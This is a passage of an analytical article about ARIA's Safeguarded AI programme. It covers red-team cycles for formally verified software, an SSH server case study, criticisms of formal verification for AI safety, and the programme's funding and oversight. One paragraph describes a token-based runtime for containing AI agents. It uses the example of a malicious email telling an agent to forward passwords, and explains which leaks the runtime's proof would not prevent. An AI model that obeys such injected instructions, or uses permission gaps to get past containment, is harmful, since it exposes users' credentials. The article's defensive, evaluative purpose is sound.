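The output checks most closely resemble the 2024 gatekeeper, since nothing the AI produces can take effect without passing them. But the proof would show only that every output goes through the checks, so a filter could still mistake a harmful command for a harmless one and let it through.

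Each cycle lasts eight weeks. For the first six, a team builds its system and verifies it against a stated specification and threat model (a description of what the attacker can do). The red team can see all of this work, which gives it time to prepare. It attacks in the seventh week and writes a report on what it tried and what happened, with instructions for reproducing any break-in. In the eighth week, the building team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

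The timetable runs for 65 weeks, from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027. Eight cycles would leave only one week for breaks, an interim workshop and the final reports, so seven is more likely. Over seven cycles, ARIA's computing allowance of up to £200,000 a cycle would total up to £1.4m, or between 40% and 56% of a team's grant.

Later applicants can receive grants of the same size but have less time, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The first teams were to start two months after the application deadline. With the same delay, a team that applied by the 31 October cut-off would start at the beginning of 2027 and have 11 months, one more than the call's minimum. A team that applied three months later would have eight months.

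### An SSH server from threat model to proof

Administrators use SSH to log in to remote computers over an encrypted connection, so a flaw in an SSH server can give an attacker control of the machine. ARIA's example target is the part of the server that deals with the network.

The threat model is a remote attacker who hasn't logged in and can send any data to the server. The proof must also cover every order in which events can happen, because of flaws like regreSSHion, which researchers disclosed in 2024. If a client took too long to log in, a timer interrupted the server to close the connection. If the server was reorganising its memory at that moment, the clean-up code could corrupt that memory, and an attacker who got the timing right could take control. Programmers had fixed a similar flaw in 2006 and later reintroduced it by accident.

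ARIA's draft specification has four conditions:

- The server either processes an input as the SSH standard requires or rejects it.
- Malformed input can't cause a memory error.
- A connection moves from one stage to the next only as the standard allows.
- The computer opens a session only after an authorised user has completed a valid login.

The last two would have ruled out a flaw that the developers of libssh, another piece of SSH software, fixed in 2018. Instead of a login request, an attacker could send the server the "login succeeded" message, which only a server is supposed to send. The server then treated the attacker as logged in.

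Read literally, the four conditions allow a server that rejects everybody, since it never processes an input wrongly or opens a session. No one would install such a server, but one that wrongly rejects logins from one type of device would also pass, and engineers might not notice until an administrator was locked out in an emergency. ARIA calls the text a sketch, and a full specification must also require valid logins to succeed.

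The proof boundary separates the code that the team verifies from the code it takes on trust. The team verifies the software that reads incoming messages, the encrypted transport, the login process and the handling of interruptions. It trusts the cryptographic routines and the operating system. Trusting the routines is fairly safe, because a team can take them from HACL* or EverCrypt, two libraries that researchers have already verified. Trusting the operating system is a much bigger assumption, since an ordinary one has millions of lines of unverified code.

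Some attacks remain possible even if every assumption is true. Somebody with a stolen key can log in, because the server correctly accepts any valid key. A legitimate user might also attack the server after logging in, which the threat model doesn't cover. A more ambitious target would include the code that runs several channels over one connection, and the most ambitious would be a complete server that could replace an existing one.

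Researchers have verified message parsers and secure-channel protocols separately. Poll and Schubert had earlier formally specified the stages of an SSH connection and found that even mature servers could violate the standard. According to ARIA, no existing system has a single machine-checked proof that covers the whole boundary.

### The eight projects

In *All Insights*, ARIA dates the article on the new projects, "Can AI help us prove software is secure?", to 29 October 2026. On the programme page, ARIA describes eight projects on software and hardware meant for real use, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

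The runtime in ARIA's call is one way to contain an agent. Each agent holds unforgeable tokens for the tools, files and network addresses it may use. For example, an agent that summarises emails might have a token to read the inbox but none to send messages. If a malicious email instructs it to forward every password it finds and the agent tries to obey, the runtime blocks the attempt. The proof would show that an agent can't do anything without the right token, and that it can't give another agent more power than it has itself. It would not show that people had handed out the tokens sensibly, and an agent that needs to send emails for its work could still send the passwords.

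It is unclear whether the red team is one of the eight projects. The average of £2.75m per project fits the budget for either kind of team, but the eight are probably all building teams, because ARIA calls them all "research projects" and planned to hire the red team under a service contract. That would be two more building teams than the maximum in the call. A separate red team would add £2m to £3m to the £22m, and so widen the gap between the sums ARIA has announced and the programme's £59m. On its funding page, ARIA mentions "a central red-teaming partner" without naming it. It now accepts applications only from building teams, which suggests that it has chosen the red team.

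If the first projects started on time, the red team attacked from 13 to 19 October, and the first cycle ended on 26 October, three days before the date of the article. The second attack is due in the week of 8 December, and the interim workshop comes after the third cycle. ARIA wants the red team's reports to be clear enough to serve as an external record, but the call does not commit ARIA to publishing them.

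AI companies are doing similar work without ARIA's money. Besides Anthropic's work on libraries, Google DeepMind spent four weeks proving the security of parts of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*. The researchers found no new flaws in the parts they analysed. When they tried older versions, the proofs failed because of flaws that Signal had already fixed. This is a useful check that the method does not "prove" faulty versions secure.

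Four weeks is shorter than one of ARIA's building phases, so verifying only a few parts of a protocol in the first cycle would no longer be exceptional for a funded team. The regular attacks by an independent team are probably the most distinctive part of ARIA's plan.

### What a week of attack can show

If the red team breaks in, the effect on the project team's claim depends on where the flaw is. The examples below use the SSH server.

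| Location of the flaw | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code | An error in the code for running several channels | The proof is still valid but covers too little |
| Specification | Response times reveal part of a password | The proof is still valid, but the property was too weak |
| Trusted component | A flaw in the operating system | One of the assumptions was false |
| Proof checker | The checker accepted an invalid proof | The server may not have the property at all |

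The second kind of flaw is the hardest to avoid. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. An outside attacker has a better chance of noticing an omission than the people who wrote the specification.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a system is secure if the red team is good at finding flaws. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of the systems have an exploitable flaw and the red team finds half of these flaws in a week. Of 100 systems, 80 survive, and 20 of those have a flaw, so the risk for a surviving system is 25%. If the red team finds only one flaw in ten, 96 systems survive and 36 of them have a flaw, so the risk is 37.5%, barely lower than the 40% before the attack. ARIA could estimate the real detection rate by having somebody secretly add flaws to copies of a few systems.

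The red team will also have more work than ARIA planned. In its call, ARIA expected the team to deal with three to five building teams at once, but there are now probably eight. If each member costs £200,000 a year (an invented figure), £2.5m pays for ten people for 15 months, with nothing left for computing. Ten people would be little more than one per system in the week of the attack. The HACMS red team had six weeks for the quadcopter alone, though ARIA's team can use the building phase to prepare.

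HACMS included an attack on ordinary software for comparison, but ARIA's description of the cycle doesn't include one. The red team could also spend a week attacking a standard SSH server with the same tools. If it broke into the standard server but not the verified one, the proof probably helped. If it broke into neither, that would be no evidence that the proof made a difference.

Attackers will also improve after the test. A valid proof still holds against a better AI model if its assumptions are true, but the model may find flaws in code the proof doesn't cover. A server that withstands attacks by the models of October 2026 could be breached by those of late 2027 through a flaw in its operating system. Because the building teams choose a new target after each cycle, the red team would need extra time to retest the old ones.

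## Outside assessments and criticisms

ARIA invited public comments on its first thesis in 2024, but the most detailed criticism is about formal verification for AI in general. Critics mainly target the paper on guaranteed safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues, and a bolder one by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that calls provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches human experts at any task). ARIA never promised that much, so some of the objections only partly apply to its programme.

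### Modelling the physical and social world

A proof is about symbols, so someone still has to show that the symbols match the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates this gap with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA engineers used a verification tool to show that the design of a landing computer had no internal errors. The proof didn't cover the descent itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If each failure has a single cause, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

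Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to refuse any sequence without a proof that it is safe for people. Dickson doubts that anyone could write the world model such a proof would need. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage. The starting data are also missing. Google scientists' map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a software developer who has maintained Hypothesis, a testing library with about a million users, says the DNA proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

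Supporters can reply that a proof doesn't have to simulate everything. Take a weight on a spring, without friction. Its total energy E never changes:

½mv² + ½kx² = E

Here m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. The first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight keeps moving. Engineers use shortcuts like this, along with tables of materials and generous safety margins, to build bridges that last for centuries without simulating their atoms.

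This is a good reply for a power grid, whose physics is well known, but not for a virus, because nobody knows of a quantity that would serve the role of energy. Engineers could prove a narrower claim, such as that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list. Biologists would then have to decide without a proof which sequences to put on the list.

The comparison with bridges also has a weakness. Design rules work partly because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. Suppose the rules set the strength of every beam but leave out how the deck sways when a crowd walks in step. A malicious designer could follow every rule and still build a bridge that collapses, and an AI system searching for the cheapest design that passes them all could produce the same bridge by accident.

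Dickson concludes that engineers will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the world, and only for short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues come close to agreeing, since in their own formula a one-in-a-million chance of error per step wears away a guarantee within a year. ARIA has also lowered its aims for some subjects, suggesting in its revised thesis that verification of models of epidemics, the climate or the economy may have to check for consistency instead of correctness.

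Dickson's examples are among the hardest available, and ARIA deliberately chose easier ones. The cyber-physical teams were the ones who could have shown that these are feasible, but they have not published a checked guarantee for a system in use. ARIA avoided this objection by moving to cybersecurity, but has not answered it.

### Specifying harm

Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people if somebody presents it out of context, so a specification that only forbids false statements can't ensure that a chatbot never misinforms anyone. The developers also can't know whether a user will read an answer in private, post it online or put it in a political speech.

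Harm is hard to specify even when it happens entirely inside computers. Engineers can describe what their own program should do and prove that attackers can't make it do anything else. Proving that the program never damages another system is much harder, because they would need to describe every way it might. A series of ordinary requests could trigger an unknown fault in another database, and a specification can't list faults nobody has found.

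One way around the problem is to restrict what a program can do instead of listing the harms it must not cause, as in ARIA's example of a runtime for AI agents. An agent without a network token can't reach the database, so it can't trigger the fault. But an agent needs some permissions to be useful, and each one allows some harm that the proof doesn't cover.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that using a world model and a safety specification only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model is accurate. It suggests that researchers spend their time on threat modelling instead, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

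ARIA now requires both a proof and red-team testing from its cybersecurity teams. A proof covers far more attacks than people could consider one by one, and the red team looks for attacks that the threat model leaves out. This combination is reasonable for an SSH server, because a published standard defines its correct behaviour.

ARIA largely concedes the objection for systems that deal with people. It asks only for specifications "defensibly close" to what the affected public would endorse, a much weaker requirement than a complete definition of harm. Nobody has written a specification that would make a general-purpose assistant safe, and ARIA's current projects don't depend on one.

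### Reaching systems of a useful size

Verifying the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 116,000 person-years at the rate of the original seL4 project. Even if AI made the work 3.5 times faster, the most favourable estimate from the seL4 studies, it would take about 33,000 person-years. A thousandfold improvement on the original rate would reduce the total to about 116. The real figures could be higher, because the calculation assumes that effort grows in proportion to the size of the code, and ARIA acknowledges that proof effort "has historically scaled poorly".

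But few people need a verified Linux. In HACMS, engineers put Linux in a compartment and proved only that nothing could get out of the compartment. Engineers could use AI to help verify the parts that many other programs rely on, such as encryption libraries and the software that reads network messages. The rest could contain faults as long as they couldn't spread.

The hardware is a harder problem. Some devices can write to a computer's memory without going through the operating system, so a faulty network card might break the compartments even if the proof about the software is correct. ARIA wants to extend proofs to hardware eventually, but this would add to the work.

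Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help people write proofs. He did not expect it to transform the earlier steps, modelling and specification, until superintelligence arrived, which he thought would be too late. The benchmarks since then support his forecast about proofs but don't test his forecast about the earlier steps, because people or other software had already written the specifications.

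AI models themselves are another obstacle. According to *Formal Verification is Overrated*, even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Treating the parameters as ordinary real numbers would simplify the proof but could make it wrong. For example, on most computers, adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 and then subtracting 10,000,000,000,000,000 gives 0, because the standard number format has too few digits to store the 1. Small errors like this can add up in a calculation with billions of steps.

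ARIA's 2024 plan mostly avoided this problem because the checker examined only the controller and its certificate, not the AI that found them. But the controller could itself be a neural network, and ARIA wanted its language to handle networks with 100 million parameters. That is at least ten times fewer than in the speaker's "very small" models, but still a great many for a proof to cover.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes another way to avoid verifying a network. Researchers trained one to add numbers, then used an automated tool to study it and write a Python program that did the same thing. They translated the program into Dafny and proved that it adds any numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has a short exact algorithm, but recognising a pedestrian in the rain may not, and for such a task the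 method might produce a program as hard to understand as the network.

For many programs, automated testing probably provides most of the benefit of a proof with much less work. A programmer states a property, such as that a sorted list is never shorter than the original, and a library such as Hypothesis searches for inputs that break it. Proofs have a clearer advantage when attackers are looking for a fault that the tests missed, so ARIA had good reason to start with security software.

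The changes of plan do not answer the objection about size, but they provide a way to test it. By the end of 2027, the cybersecurity teams should be able to show how much code they have verified and what it cost.

### Matching the proof to the machine

Dickson rejects the claim by Dalrymple and colleagues that people could rely on proof certificates with minimal trust in each other. In Dickson's example, a laboratory buys a DNA synthesis machine that comes with a valid proof of safety. The laboratory would still need to know that the proof describes this particular machine, because the manufacturer might have made a mistake or hidden a back door in the circuits. An inspector might have to take the machine apart to find out, and giving inspectors that much access would create security problems of its own. The situation is worse for a chatbot on the internet, because the user can't examine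 the computer that runs it.

Cryptographic fingerprints and proofs of inference can partly check software, though a fingerprint helps only if the computer reports it accurately. Neither method reveals a badly calibrated sensor or a back door in a chip.

In its revised thesis, ARIA concedes this objection too. Dickson expects that guarantees for physical systems will require intensive and continuous inspection, and the programme has so far published nothing that contradicts him.

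### AI systems that nobody has verified

Certifying a power grid's controller does not make a chatbot any safer. *Formal Verification is Overrated* gives two reasons why verified tools can't replace general AI. The first is that ordinary software won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using unverified AI for those tasks. The second is that it is hard to keep a capable tool from becoming an agent. If a tool can name the best next action, a user can write a short loop that asks for an action, carries it out and asks again.

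In 2024, Dalrymple proposed an agreement to deploy powerful AI only with guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro want something similar, with global industry standards that would require powerful hardware to check a proof before running a program. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making AGI illegal without quantitative safety limits, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. All three proposals depend on political decisions, which better mathematics can make easier but can't replace.

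ARIA has conceded this objection more fully than any other, by giving up on an agreement and aiming for resilience instead. It argues, more modestly, that verified software can protect people even from attackers who use unverified AI.

That answer covers only some of the dangers. A verified SSH server can't prevent an AI system from persuading an administrator to hand over a key, or from doing harm that involves no protected computer. So the objection still applies to any claim that the programme makes general AI safe, but much less to the narrower claim that it can reduce the damage from cyberattacks.

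### Support for the approach

The critics support much of what ARIA is doing now. Dickson wants engineers to keep verifying code because AI may soon run power plants and water treatment works. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports formal verification and broadly favours using AI to develop verified software as one part of a larger portfolio, but objects to calling this a substitute for other AI safety work. These endorsements carry some weight because the critics think the field has promised too much.

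Tegmark and Omohundro are more optimistic. In the paper that Dickson criticises, they compare automated theorem proving to fields that machine learning was about to transform in 2014, and hope that AI will soon verify code without human help. This prediction has held up well for short tasks. However, Tegmark's support for ARIA's general approach is not independent, because he was one of the researchers who developed it with Dalrymple.

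A specialist newsletter on guaranteed-safe AI gave the cancellation of the machine-learning strand a mixed reception. Its author thought commercial models probably would acquire the skills ARIA wanted, but was surprised that ARIA had not allowed for this in its 2024 plan. The criticism is fair, because the plan relied on frontier models throughout, so their future progress was one of the most important things to forecast. The author also knew of at least one venture that had started with the £18m grant in mind and seemed likely to continue without it.

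The same newsletter warned that investment in automated mathematics won't improve AI security by default. Companies can make a profit or build a reputation by solving famous problems instead. This is an argument for ARIA's cybersecurity strand, which pays teams to use the new methods on software that attackers care about.

### Awards to American companies

Public criticism of ARIA has mostly been about money, and very little of it concerns Safeguarded AI. In their 2026 investigation for Democracy for Sale and the Guardian, Amin and Wichers found that £52m of about £400m, or 13%, had gone to 12 companies. Nine were based in the United States. The other three were headquartered there and set up British branches shortly before winning their awards.

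Rain Neuromorphics, a chip company backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, received almost £9m. Amin and Wichers could not establish whether it was still trading, and ARIA has closed one of Rain's two contracts. Normal Computing opened its British branch three weeks before its £6m project began. The venture capital firm Pillar VC received £10.9m to run fellowships for AI researchers, one day after it incorporated a British subsidiary.

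Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said it was "unclear" how such awards meet the aims of the ARIA Act or the government's commitment to regional innovation. ARIA replied that it funds international organisations to bring scientific capabilities to the UK, and that its contracts ensure the benefits return there. Amin and Wichers understand that companies must pay ARIA a royalty on intellectual property they commercialise abroad, but they could not find out how this works. Normal Computing told them it had spent about 150% of the value of its award in the UK.

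ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) reports that 14.6% of that year's funding was awarded outside the UK, which is consistent with the agency's claim that over 80% goes to UK-based teams. But the figure doesn't settle the critics' complaint, which is about who owns the funded companies and will profit from their inventions, because an American company's new London branch probably counts as a British recipient.

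Amin and Wichers name six of the 12 companies. None of the six is among the teams that ARIA names for Safeguarded AI, and the article does not mention the programme. But the same question could arise about Safeguarded AI, because Galois, an American company, is building the Metron benchmark with ARIA's money. Galois plans to publish its software and measures, so researchers in Britain and elsewhere could use them.

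In a critical report, the environmental campaign organisation ETC Group asks whether ARIA's work is "moonshot" science or "geopolitical grift". The report opens with ARIA's support for solar geoengineering experiments, which belong to a different programme from Safeguarded AI.

Clifford's move to Anthropic relates more directly to Safeguarded AI because the funded teams can spend part of their computing budgets on Anthropic's models. No evidence has emerged that this influenced the programme. ARIA could remove most of the doubt by publishing how much its teams pay each AI company.

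### Transparency

The government exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, at Cummings's urging. Democracy for Sale later won a legal challenge establishing that ARIA must answer requests for environmental information. ARIA said in one reply that it had no biodiversity plan because it owned no land.

This exemption covers all of ARIA's work, and it makes Safeguarded AI harder to judge. Nobody can use the Act to request the machine-learning teams' proposals, the cyber-physical teams' reports or the reviews that decided whether the infrastructure teams would continue. Without the exemption, ARIA might still have had grounds to withhold some of these, for example to protect a company's trade secrets, but it would have had to give reasons.

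ARIA considers itself the most transparent research funder in the UK, Grove (2026) reports in *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*, a Times Higher Education article. It bases the claim on its regularly updated descriptions of projects and funding calls. The claim is partly true for Safeguarded AI, since ARIA has published the programme's theses and calls in unusual detail, including the game theory behind the original plan. But its list of projects leaves out all nine cyber-physical teams, and it publishes few results.

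### Audits and parliamentary oversight

ARIA's founding law lets it avoid ministerial review for its first ten years. George Freeman, a former science minister who is now deputy chair of the Commons science and technology committee, told Grove that he had supported ARIA because other funders were too slow and bureaucratic. He does not want ministers to control it, but he thinks its chair and board must appear before the science committee and the Public Accounts Committee to explain their strategy, criteria and performance.

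Several people already check parts of ARIA's work. The table is based mainly on ARIA's annual report for the year to March 2026.

| Check | Carried out by | Subject | Does it judge this programme's results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the accounts | National Audit Office | ARIA's finances | No |
| Internal audit of programme monitoring | Forvis Mazars, an accountancy firm | ARIA's procedures | No |
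| Review of the Board | An outside facilitator | How well the Board works | No |
| Annual programme review | ARIA | Whether each programme is still relevant | Perhaps, but ARIA does not appear to publish it |

ARIA reports a clean opinion from the external audit. The internal auditors gave its programme monitoring their highest rating, "Substantial", and asked for one low-priority improvement. This is evidence that ARIA follows its own procedures for tracking projects, but not that the projects themselves are good.

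The annual report gives Safeguarded AI as an example of ARIA changing its portfolio in response to what it has learned. In his letter as chair, Clifford writes that ARIA has revised its AI programmes while "staying true to their original intent". This is a generous description of Safeguarded AI, which still develops tools for mathematical guarantees but no longer aims for the international agreement that was supposed to follow.

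Terence Kealey, a former vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, told Grove that the government had set up ARIA "without even an attempt at a cost-benefit model". He asks whether DARPA made technology advance faster than it would have otherwise. ARIA cancelled Safeguarded AI's machine-learning strand because it expected companies to do most of that work anyway, which makes the same question particularly awkward for the programme. AI companies are now verifying software too, so an evaluation would have to show what the funded teams achieved beyond the companies' own work.

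Steven Chu, who set up a similar agency for energy research when he was US energy secretary, described another standard to Grove. If a project depends on several things working, researchers should start with the ones that could make it fail, not those most likely to produce a good progress report. By that standard, ARIA should have kept working on world models of physical systems, the riskiest technical step in the 2024 plan. Verified software was a sensible but less risky choice for 2026.

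ARIA has introduced its own interim measures, which Grove's article groups under community, capability and capital. They include whether new technologies are emerging and how many companies have started as a result of its funding. By February 2026, ARIA had counted 15 new companies and nine others that had opened a British headquarters. These totals cover the whole agency, and a new company would be weak evidence that a proof certificate makes a power grid safer.

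No independent evaluation of Safeguarded AI or study of its value for money appears to be public. The planned red-team reports would be the nearest equivalent, because the red team has a reason to find faults. But ARIA pays the red team, chooses the targets with the building teams and has not promised to publish the reports, which would also cover only the cybersecurity strand. The theory and the tools would need other reviewers, such as verification engineers who have not received money from the programme and could try the software on a system of their own.
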